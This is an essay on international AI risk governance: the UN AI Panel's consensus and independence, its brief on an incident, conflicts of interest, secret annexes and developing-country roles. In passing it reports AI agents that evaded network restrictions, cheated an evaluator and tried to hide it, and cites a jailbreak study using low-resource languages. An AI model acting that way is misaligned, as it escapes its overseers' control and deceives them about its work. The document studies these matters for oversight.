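A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, accused the Panel of presenting a "smoothed broad consensus". They argued that forty experts from different disciplines and regions are bound to disagree, and that an independent panel is valuable because it can show where. They overstated the Panel's disclaimer, quoting it as saying that no member endorses every point, when the Panel had written only that no member is *expected* to. Their main criticism still holds,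 because although all 40 members may have agreed with everything, readers cannot tell whether they did.

The Panel's mandate only partly justifies keeping its own divisions private. The Panel could argue that the mandate concerns disagreement in the science, which it can document without revealing those divisions, as it does in places, for instance when it contrasts American and Danish evidence on lost work. But if members disagree about how much weight those studies deserve, that is a scientific disagreement too, and the members decide which studies a minister will read about.

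Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish how it decides when members differ, how it treats minority positions and how much agreement counts as consensus. They also ask for meeting summaries, records of deliberation and replies to expert feedback. The Panel could do all of this without governments' permission. Detailed minutes might make members more guarded in meetings, so it would be safer to start by publishing replies to written comments, as the IPCC already does.

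They said it was unclear whether governments filter the Panel's work, as they do with the IPCC's summaries, but the FAQ already gave a partial answer, which is that the findings are not subject to UN review or approval. The Panel does not seem to have replied in public to the charge about smoothing, but its next publication dealt with one disputed question more openly.

### What the September brief separates

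On 21 September 2026, the Panel published its first thematic brief, on the attack on Hugging Face. The brief draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research, according to its UN page, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says the brief separates what the incident shows from what could happen later.

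The Panel found that between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and that no human directed the individual steps. It also found that several layers of protection had failed at once, including network isolation and the handling of passwords and other credentials.

By extrapolation, the same mechanisms could lead to more serious trouble with more capable agents. The Panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. It gives no probability or date for a severe case, but it does not treat this uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

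Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) quote the brief's separate sentence on the most disputed outcomes in their critique, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. In it, the Panel wrote that some experts find human marginalisation or extinction plausible while others dismiss them as "highly unlikely", and that no reliable estimate exists. This improves on "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" because readers at least learn that experts disagree. But the sentence doesn't include either side's reasons or indicate whether the Panel's own members are divided.

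Interpretation falls between the findings and the extrapolation, and is harder to label. For example, one observation is that some agents used the word "sacrifice" for an action that might lose them their reward. The Panel was interpreting these agents' messages when it wrote that they "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group. A prediction that more capable agents would cooperate against their developers would be an extrapolation.

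Tucker and colleagues object to the interpretation. They argue that an agent's written reasoning reflects only what is plausible given its training data and the text it is processing, so researchers should not infer motives from it. The Panel had explained in the brief that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour, but "willingly" is hard to read that way, so the critics have a fair point about the wording. However, they treat it as settled that such systems have no intentions, although experts disagree about that too.

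### Misalignment or misconduct?

The larger dispute is over what caused the attack. The Panel emphasises misalignment, in which a capable system consistently works towards a goal that conflicts with its user's intentions. It treats this differently from an ordinary malfunction because greater competence usually reduces random mistakes but can make misalignment worse, since a better planner is better at pursuing the wrong goal (quoted in Common Dreams, *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*).

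Tucker and colleagues reply that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. If a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and barely enforces its rules, harmful shortcuts are the logical result. They see a familiar failure of security and oversight, and they want the law to hold the company liable.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. The Panel said in its press release that the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected, but it considered the training methods a more serious concern. It also said in the brief that courts deciding liability would have trouble establishing causation and determining what counts as reasonable care.

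A well-written dissent could have made the dispute useful to governments. Both sides might have agreed on a new test of the same agents, with a legitimate way to succeed and rules that the developer enforces. If the agents stopped cheating, that would support the critics' explanation, and governments might only need to ask for better-designed tests. If the agents kept looking for ways out, that would support the Panel's emphasis on training, and governments would need to ask developers to change how they train agents.

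### Three members, one afternoon

Several members spoke at an event in New York on the day the brief came out. An AFP reporter asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had warned that the people building AI think it "could kill us all" before 2030. The exchange is in The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*.

Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive and member of the Panel, answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful" and that scientists should work out what they do and don't know. Ressa complained that people talk about AI risk as if either everyone will die or it doesn't matter. Bengio distinguished between what scientists know and what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" from it, where experts still disagree. He called for a rational global discussion that would include the severity of the risks.

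These remarks differ in emphasis but don't contradict each other, and nobody in the article disputes a finding in the brief. Barral warned about the effects of alarm, while Bengio wanted to keep the question of severity open. In the press release, Bengio had also said that the incident raised "serious questions about the way AI agents are currently trained".

News coverage could still give readers opposite impressions of the Panel. The Straits Times reported that UN experts were warning against apocalyptic language, while Common Dreams reported that the Panel thought existing safeguards were "unraveling". Both headlines were accurate. But Barral's remark could mean that she considers a catastrophe unlikely, or only that frightening people is a bad way to inform them. Only the first would be a disagreement about risk, and a government shouldn't have to work out which she meant from an answer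 to a reporter.

### What speed costs

The Panel published the brief 67 days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and 26 days after METR published its investigation. The Panel labelled the brief an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updates at the same address, with earlier versions listed below them. This is a sensible way to publish quickly, because readers can see what the Panel later corrects.

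But governments may act on the brief before it is corrected. Secretary-General Guterres endorsed it the same day and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with it, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. At least some outside scrutiny had therefore yet to happen. He also noted a call for countries to explore creating an institution that could convene them when AI systems cross capability thresholds. An error in the brief could have entered that discussion before anyone caught it. The press release repeats a sentence within a single quotation, which is harmless but suggests haste, and a similar lapse in the findings might do harm.

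Oweke points out that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the Panel's annual reports. An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years and the equivalent cycle for biodiversity takes three, partly because reviewers examine successive drafts.

| Publication | Pace | Review | How disagreement appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report | About a year between full editions | Specialists, then advisers, companies and civil society | Range of expert views; procedures allow dissents |
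| UN Panel's annual report | Four months for the first | No published rules | "Broad consensus" |
| UN Panel's September brief | 26 days after METR's report | Lighter than for annual reports | A sentence on experts' views of extinction |
| IPCC assessment | Six to seven years | Experts and governments, over several drafts | Differing views explained, and recorded on request |

The IPCC's pace would be far too slow for measuring what AI models can do. At the rate the UN Panel cites for software tasks, the length of task AI systems can complete would double 10 to 18 times in six years. A longer review could work for slower subjects, such as the effect of AI on children's development, where a quick answer may be less useful.

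Short deadlines also strengthen the case for publishing dissents. It can take many meetings to find wording that 40 people accept, but two members can write an objection in a day. The Panel could give members a week to attach objections to a brief and then answer them in the next version. Readers would get a less tidy document, but they would know which parts the authors had not had time to settle.

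### The Oxford proposal

In April 2025, while governments were still negotiating the Panel's design, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a more political arrangement in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. A committee of 15 to 20 experts without direct ties to industry or government would draft an annual report with help from four working groups, one of which could suggest thresholds for capabilities and risk. The experts would adopt a norm of including "all credible positions" on an issue.

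An advisory council of 40 governments would then review the draft. Any member government could add a footnote of dissent. The council could change the text if two-thirds of its members agreed. It would aim to approve the final report by consensus, but a two-thirds majority would be enough.

This would stop a single government from holding up the report, which is a risk under the IPCC's consensus rule. If all 40 members voted, 14 would be needed to block approval. The footnotes would also show which countries objected to which findings. Morse and colleagues expected governments to be more likely to use the report if they had a role in it, and the agricultural assessment that several major countries rejected suggests that their acceptance matters.

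The power to amend is a problem because 27 of the council's 40 governments could rewrite a finding that every expert supported, or delete a credible position that the experts had included. Such a majority is plausible. If seats on the council mirrored UN membership, the bloc of 134 developing countries would hold about 28 of them. Its members would often disagree, and the proposal would reserve some seats by region and encourage the election of leading AI countries. But any coalition of that size could override the experts, whatever its politics.

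The General Assembly did not create such a council. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel, but the richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Adding the council's amending power now would end the independence the Panel advertises. It would also let governments soften the evidence for a threshold before they had to decide whether to adopt it.

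The Panel could still use the two-thirds rule among its own members. A finding would need the support of at least 27 of the 40, and up to 13 could publish a dissent. "Broad consensus" would then have a definite meaning, and a minister could see how many members had objected. A majority might stop looking for common ground once it had 27 votes, so the Panel should have to discuss each objection before it votes.

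Governments could add footnotes too, as long as they kept them out of the scientific text, where readers might mistake a diplomatic objection for an expert's. The footnotes would fit better in the record of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly can also question the co-chairs up to twice a year, so a government that thinks a finding is wrong could say so and cite its evidence before the next annual report.

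## How are specialists from affected sectors brought in, and what must stay unpublished?

A panel that records every dissent among its members can still miss an objection that none of them knows enough to raise. Judging by the short biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, most of the 40 people on the UN Panel work in AI or computer science. The others include a philosopher, a physicist, a journalist and a specialist in children's rights. None of the biographies mentions virology, electricity grids or banking supervision.

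### What AI researchers cannot judge alone

AI researchers can test whether a model can break into a power company's control system, but they can't say how long the power would stay off. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The operators restored it within hours because they could send staff to close the breakers by hand. A grid with more automation and fewer staff might have taken much longer to recover.

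Researchers can measure how many people believe a model's fake report that a bank is failing. Whether the report would start a run depends on things that banking supervisors know, such as how much of the bank's money is uninsured and how fast the central bank can lend. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day in March 2023, about a quarter of its deposits. Most of those deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers could have lost money if the bank failed before they withdrew it.

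In biology, somebody has to know which laboratory step stops an attacker. The threshold in the invented epidemic example is a rise in the chance of producing the weapon from 0.02 to 0.06. It would be useless if some other step were the real obstacle.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of question directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked in a laboratory four hours a day without guidance from staff. Their tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus they produced was harmless and is used by doctors in gene therapy.

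A random draw gave 77 of the 153 participants internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Models that outscore human experts on a written virology test had not visibly helped novices finish the work.

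There were weaker signs that AI helped. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%) and did so about six days sooner. With few exceptions, more of its members reached each intermediate step. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If a framework set its threshold at a doubling of that chance, this trial could not show whether the models had reached it.

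The laboratory work also showed why the models helped so little, which a benchmark score could not have done. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

The specialists had expected growing cells to be hard, because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. The later tasks were harder than expected. In a companion survey, subject experts and forecasters with good track records had predicted that 12% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. A framework should therefore ask specialists to design and run trials rather than rely only on their estimates.

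So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. A trial would need roughly 370 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 6%, as in the epidemic example. Choosing a substitute task that more novices can complete would be cheaper than recruiting that many people.

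Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. The results therefore don't show whether a novice could complete the whole process alone. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst case, since both models and users are improving. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. Their results came out six months after the last session, so a government that wants this evidence in time needs a laboratory and an approved protocol ready before the next model arrives.

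### Working groups, rotating reviewers and open calls

The simplest way to bring specialists in is a standing working group for each sector. A dozen grid engineers, for example, could meet through the year and check every finding about electricity before the main panel adopts it. The UN General Assembly has already allowed the UN Panel to create working groups and consult outside experts informally. Informal advice is quick, but readers can't tell who gave it, so the Panel should publish the names of the people it consults.

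Reviewers should rotate, because people who stay for years become attached to their earlier findings. Replacing a third of them each year would leave enough members who remember why the group reached its conclusions. Short terms also suit people with other jobs, since a power company may lend an engineer for ten days but not for three years.

Open calls for evidence can reach people the panel has never heard of. They work best with narrow questions, because a hospital manager can say in ten minutes how long the wards could cope without a network but is unlikely to comment on a hundred-page draft.

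### How the EU drafted its Code

A very large number of people took part in drafting the EU's Code of Practice. The European Commission's AI Office first leaned towards drafting it behind closed doors but opened the process under public and political pressure, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. An initial consultation drew almost 430 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* (2024). By the end, the AI Office had counted more than 1,400 participants, 18 meetings and over 1,600 responses to three drafts, according to its closing message in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

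The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the kinds of participants: model developers, companies that build on the models, industry associations, civil society groups, copyright holders, academics and independent experts. EU member states took part through their own board, and public bodies from around the world observed.

Each of the four working groups covered a type of rule: transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, or company governance. None was for a sector such as health or electricity. A virologist would have been one of about 300 people in a group where ten preselected speakers spoke at each meeting, according to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*. Everyone else could answer polls, submit questions or fill in a questionnaire. The chairs and vice-chairs, 13 experts appointed by the Commission, did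 all the writing.

Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, found that 15 American companies made up nearly half of those invited. Civil society groups got one workshop, after the third draft, and one participant said the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible. The European Commission had promised all participants minutes of the developers' workshops, but the campaigners' sources said the minutes never arrived. As the drafting neared its end, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, also accused the Commission of giving a few American companies privileged access.

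A technology trade association made the opposite complaint on its blog. The post, Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, objected that developers made up only 4% of participants although they knew the technology best. It also said that participants had just ten days to comment on the first draft.

Both complaints can be accurate, because developers were heavily outnumbered in the large meetings but had the chairs' attention in the small ones. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". That claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's description of dedicated workshops for developers.

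It is less clear how much the access changed the text. Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one, though the chairs may have had their own reasons for the change. Some outside organisations were satisfied. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include large technology companies, said the final Code reflected most of its recommendations.

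An international framework could avoid much of this by keeping its sector groups small and publishing their membership. The head of a European writers' organisation had to copy names from her screen during meetings to find out who else was there. Before each new draft appears, the framework should publish the minutes of any meeting with developers. It should also pay small organisations for their time, because many civil society groups had only one or two people to follow the whole process.

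### Who has to declare an interest?

The Commission, which had 1,600 responses to read, also hired three consultancies to support the drafting. According to the campaigners' sources, they reviewed or summarised written comments. One had recently won a Microsoft partner award, another belonged to Accenture, which works with several developers, and the third had Google and Meta as paying members. Euronews (2025) reported that the campaigners announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. A professor of public management told them that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. But a framework should still require support staff to declare their interests, because whoever summarises a specialist's comment influences what the chairs learn from it.

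Oweke counts four people among the UN Panel's 40 members whose primary jobs are at large American technology firms. These are probably the members the United Nations lists at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. A wider definition would add at least one more, a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops AI models. The General Assembly limited each organisation to two members but set no limit for the industry as a whole.

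If a finding needed 27 votes out of 40, those four votes could change the result only when between 23 and 26 of the other members supported it. Those four members could have more influence over the drafting. They are worth including because they know how companies test models before release. But the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that even a highly competent panel can lose authority if people allege that its members have conflicts of interest. Such allegations don't always concern companies. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel, Ukraine raised a possible conflict involving an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

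Candidates for the UN Panel must disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep that information up to date. But the resolution doesn't require anyone to publish it. Tucker and colleagues compare this with what three older bodies do.

| Body | How it handles members' interests |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Publishes individual forms in a searchable database |
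| WHO | Discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports |
| IPCC | Has a standing committee review individual forms in confidence |
| UN Panel | Requires disclosure but had published no individual declarations by July 2026 |

Members may be more candid on a confidential form, but readers have to trust the committee. The medicines agency's approach lets anyone check whether an expert who plays down a danger has a stake in the product. Tucker and colleagues recommend that approach for the UN Panel, and it seems right for people whose findings could affect the value of a few very large companies. Declarations should also cover close relatives, as a regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) requires for the EU's scientific panel on AI.

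Publishing an interest doesn't remove it, so Tucker and colleagues also want a standing committee and rules on when members must step aside. The rules would have to cover employees of competing developers, because they also have an interest in findings about their rivals. Members with an interest could explain technical evidence to the others without drafting the finding or voting on it. Disclosure should also cover funding. The UN Panel names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but doesn't publish the amounts or conditions.

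The biology trial had a similar issue. Two funders each had one representative on the advisory board that authorised its publication. One of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Hong and colleagues disclose this.

### What attackers and competitors should not see

That board, which included specialists in virology, biosecurity and national security, also considered whether publishing the trial would be ethically risky. An AI panel will repeatedly have to make the same judgment about laboratory methods and unrepaired software flaws. It will also have to handle commercial secrets, such as the test scores of unreleased models.

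Companies and officials can use security or commercial secrecy as an excuse to hide too much. A journalist asked the European Commission for the 2023 risk report that the social media company X had to file under EU law. The Commission refused to assess whether it could release the report, citing X's commercial interests, an investigation and an audit. The European Ombudswoman found it unreasonable for the Commission to rely on a general presumption of secrecy without examining the report, according to Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access*. An AI framework should likewise withhold only particular items, never a whole document by default.

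The record of each threshold could then have two parts.

| Public record | Restricted annex |
|---|---|
| The threshold and the action it triggers | The exact test tasks and questions |
| The path to harm, in outline | The steps that stop most attackers, and how a model gets past them |
| The range of expert estimates, with dissents and reasons | Evidence that would itself help an attacker |
| The type of test, the number of trials and the margin of error | Scores of unreleased models and weaknesses in their safeguards |
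| A list of what is in the annex, with a reason and an expiry date for each item | The items themselves |

In the epidemic example, the public record would include the rule that governments restrict a model if, compared with internet search, it triples the share of novices who complete a harmless substitute for the production step. Only the annex would name the substitute, which keeps attackers from learning which skill to practise and stops developers from training a model to do badly on that one task.

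Most of the information the panel withholds can be published later. The panel could publish a software flaw once users have had time to fix it, and a test score once the model is on sale. Some biological details might stay secret for decades, but a named official should have to renew the restriction and give a reason each time.

### How could outsiders check the annex?

A secret annex lets a government justify almost any decision by citing material that nobody else can read, such as the unpublished evaluation behind the American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

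One safeguard is to set the criteria before the test. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial started, and their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group. A panel could do the same for a secret test by publishing a digital fingerprint of the annex, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could later use it to confirm that nobody had changed the threshold after seeing the results, but not that the threshold was sensible.

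For that, some outsiders have to read the annex. A group of security-cleared reviewers from several countries, including sector specialists and known critics of the panel, could publish answers to fixed questions:

- Does the annex support the public finding?
- Does it contain contrary evidence that the public record leaves out?
- Have models with similar results received similar treatment?
- Which items would now be safe to publish?

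A reviewer should be free to say "no" publicly without revealing the details. The reviewers should also approve the public summary, because officials who write their own can leave out dissent, as the American government did in its 2002 public account of Iraq's weapons. A developer whose model crosses a threshold should see the evidence about that model and have a chance to reply, but should not see its competitors' results.

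Anyone who is refused an item could appeal to an independent referee. At least for commercial secrets, the referee would need more power than the European Ombudsman, whose findings don't bind the Commission. Wrongly releasing a test score loses a company some money, but wrongly releasing a method for making a pathogen could kill people, and the release couldn't be undone. For details of that kind, it would be safer if the referee could only order the panel to reconsider and publish the fact that it had done so.

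The hardest part would be finding reviewers. Few people understand pathogen research well enough to judge such an annex, and many of them depend on a government or a developer for funding. A country with no reviewer of its own would have to trust those chosen by others.

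## How can countries that do not build frontier AI have a real say?

Very few countries build frontier AI models or can test them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13, so the United States and China produced 88% of the total.

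The Panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It did not list the countries that have this expertise, but membership in the international network of government AI institutes is a rough guide. Of the network's ten founding members in 2024, Kenya was the only one from Africa, and none was from Latin America.

The gap is just as wide in responding to incidents such as cyberattacks. High-income countries have 500 response teams, while low-income countries have six. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, gave these World Bank figures in HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The World Bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, so most of them have no such team.

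### Why these countries have a claim

Countries without frontier developers bear risks they did not choose and can't inspect. A government that declines to buy a model still can't stop a criminal abroad from using it against the country's banks. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres described the spread of AI as an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent".

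These countries also have local knowledge that developers lack. The Panel warned that safeguards may not fit local patterns of misuse, and gave the example of an East African scam that uses local languages and mobile money. A tester in California who checks only for fake bank emails in English would miss it.

Weak safeguards in one language can endanger people who don't speak it. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach found that GPT-4 helped with under 1% of harmful requests in English. When they translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, they got past the safeguards 79% of the time, counting an attack as successful if any of the languages worked. GPT-4 is out of date, but the problem persists. According to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*, Vukosi Marivate, a South African member of the UN Panel, said in November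 2026 that models perform worse and may be less safe in many languages, including African and Caribbean Creole ones.

This can change whether a model crosses a threshold. In the invented epidemic example, safeguards failed to stop a tenth of attempts, and the model caused 100 expected deaths a year. If attackers could raise that share to half by translating their requests, expected deaths would rise to 500 a year, and an evaluator who tested only in English would miss the increase.

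People in Barbados are entitled to decide how much risk they will accept, and they know their own hospitals and banks best. That doesn't mean every country needs its own estimate of how much a model helps with virology.

### What a seat allows

The UN's Western group, which includes Australia, Canada, Israel, Turkey and the United States, makes up about 15% of UN members but has 15 of the 40 seats on the UN Panel, or 38%. African countries make up 28% of members and have eight seats, or 20%. The panel is still spread across countries much more widely than the AI industry, with only four of its 40 members coming from the United States or China.

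Members serve in a personal capacity, so the Ugandan member doesn't speak for Uganda. Nationality is also only a rough guide to local knowledge. Alvitta Ottley, the member from Saint Kitts and Nevis, for example, works at a university in St. Louis, Missouri.

Judged by attendance alone, one UN meeting almost closed the gap in participation in AI governance talks. The Panel cited a UN trade agency's finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were not engaged in major discussions on AI governance. Governments then met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion of AI, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*.

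But those countries could do little at the Dialogue except speak. A June 2025 draft of the UN General Assembly's terms limited it to two days a year. If all 193 member states spoke during 12 hours of meetings, each would have less than four minutes, with no time left for scientists or companies. Under the draft, two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, would choose the main topics and write the summary.

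| Participant | Can propose | Can amend | Can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the UN Panel | Topics and findings | Drafts, with the other members | Unclear without published rules |
| Government nominee advising the Safety Report | Comments on a draft | Nothing, since the writers choose which comments to accept | Nothing |
| Government at the Global Dialogue | Ideas and priorities | Nothing, since the co-chairs write the summary | Nothing |
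| Government in the IPCC | Questions for the reports to answer | The summary, line by line | Approval of the summary, at least for a time |

*The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* (Bąk, Sarin and Mak, 2026), published a week before the Geneva meeting, proposes how countries that attend could gain influence. It calls for the Dialogue to end with a short list of workstreams, a named and regionally balanced group in charge of them, a reporting cycle, and a formal way for outsiders to submit evidence. A government that raised a problem in July could then find out the following year what had been done about it.

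### Did developing-country authors change the IPCC?

The IPCC has had the same imbalance among its authors for decades. *Who participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and why* (Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar, 2011) found that 45% of countries had never had an author, and that Europeans and North Americans made up more than three quarters of all authors. The share from developing countries and economies in transition has since grown, from 37% of the experts selected for the fifth assessment to 44% of the 721 selected for the sixth, which was completed in 2023.

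It is much harder to show that the extra authors changed the findings. IPCC authors assess published research, and if most of it comes from rich countries, authors from Kenya and Norway will be reading the same papers. Research on AI has the same problem. The UN Panel says that evidence on AI's effects comes mainly from high-income, English-speaking settings, and that economic studies concentrate on large firms and formal jobs. An expert from Senegal can point out that nobody has studied street traders, but will have no study of them to cite.

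Governments influenced how the IPCC's 1995 report presented the money value of deaths from climate change. Economists had based this value on what people would pay to reduce their risk, so a death in a rich country counted for about 15 times as much as one in a poor country. Delegates from developing countries objected. The economists kept the figures in their chapter, but the summary that governments approved acknowledged that such valuations were controversial. The delegates had identified a value judgement that the economists had treated as a technical choice, and people from the countries where lives were given a lower value were the most likely to notice it.

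### The fight over governments' role in the UN Panel

This history helps explain why developing countries wanted governments to have some influence over the UN Panel. According to Oweke, who represented their negotiating bloc, the bloc asked for a way for governments to guide the Panel's administration and governance, and for more involvement in nominating experts. Richer countries refused, and Oweke describes their refusal as fervent, though he was negotiating against them.

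Their reason was scientific independence, and the IPCC's recent troubles support their case. Governments that help to approve a report can weaken it or delay it. Both sides also wanted to protect the experts from large technology companies and from the UN's own agencies, which compete for money and mandates. Governments drew on a group of agencies for the secretariat to avoid giving one UN technology office control of it.

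Under the June 2025 draft, states could nominate candidates, but the Secretary-General would only have to give their nominations "due consideration" before recommending a closed list of 40. A government that dislikes one name on a closed list can't replace it without rejecting the other 39. This makes it harder for countries to trade seats, but it also leaves much of the choice to the Secretary-General's staff.

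Richer countries were right to keep governments away from the text, but a government loses very little from this if it has unofficial channels. The American government can question a developer's chief executive and has its own federal testers. Burkina Faso has neither advantage, so it depends far more on what the Panel decides to study.

Governments could help choose the questions the Panel addresses, as they do at the IPCC, without influencing its answers. For example, any ten governments from at least three regions could require the Panel to address a question in its next annual report. The experts would decide how to answer it, and could say that there was too little evidence. The draft provided for a review of the Panel and the Dialogue during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027, and that review would be the natural time to propose this rule.

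### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November 2026, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Gill told Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that the summit grew out of concern about AI models that had hacked into websites and acted against their users' goals. He wanted to broaden a debate that usually centres on a few laboratories in the United States and China, because AI can also do harm wherever people use it without adequate safeguards.

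At the General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Gill said more loosely that 135 countries had mentioned AI, "including its risks".

Advance estimates of attendance ranged from about 150 (HeadTopics) to more than 250 (a UN notice cited in Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*). The organisers expected ministers from Norway and Finland, the heads of AI safety institutes, a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts. WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates sent a minister of state and that the UN Panel held its second meeting alongside the summit. French President Emmanuel Macron and Microsoft President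 Brad Smith sent video messages.

One roundtable covered risk management, including model evaluations, incidents and national capacity, and the other covered access, languages and culture. The organisers left out military uses and did not plan to produce a negotiated text.

The hosts then issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. In it they urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed that every country get a basic level of computing power through regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that run most AI). Governments, businesses and philanthropies would provide these pools together. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had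 also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

The declaration contains no firm promise of money. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but Berliner Zeitung found no named donors and no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

### A framework within a year

According to Arab News, Guterres asked countries at the summit to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within the next year. His joint call with Barbados asked member states only to "begin discussions" on such a framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. A government could therefore satisfy the joint call by starting talks, even if no framework is developed within the year.

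Noroeste lists what Guterres wants the framework to include:

- shared safety measures;
- common approaches to testing;
- clear safeguards and standards;
- basic transparency requirements;
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
- support so that every country can put these into practice.

None of these is a threshold for intervention, although standards could include thresholds. Independent evaluators could report that a model had become dangerous, and no government would have to respond. Gill described the framework as a structure on which countries could build their own safety systems, with common terms and comparable evaluations, and said it would not be a treaty or a regulation. Countries could then agree on what they had measured even if they disagreed about how much risk to accept.

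There is little time before the deadline. Gill pointed to the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, a Swiss AI summit in June and a G20 summit in Manchester in December, but the deadline will have passed by the December summit. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. He said he would recommend that his successor pay special attention to control of AI, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, but the successor doesn't have to adopt his timetable.

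### Mottley's off switch

Mottley made the most specific demand at Bridgetown. Someone asked her whether a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and whether her government needed an "off switch" to cut access to a model in an emergency. She said yes to both and argued that the switch should be a condition of purchase.

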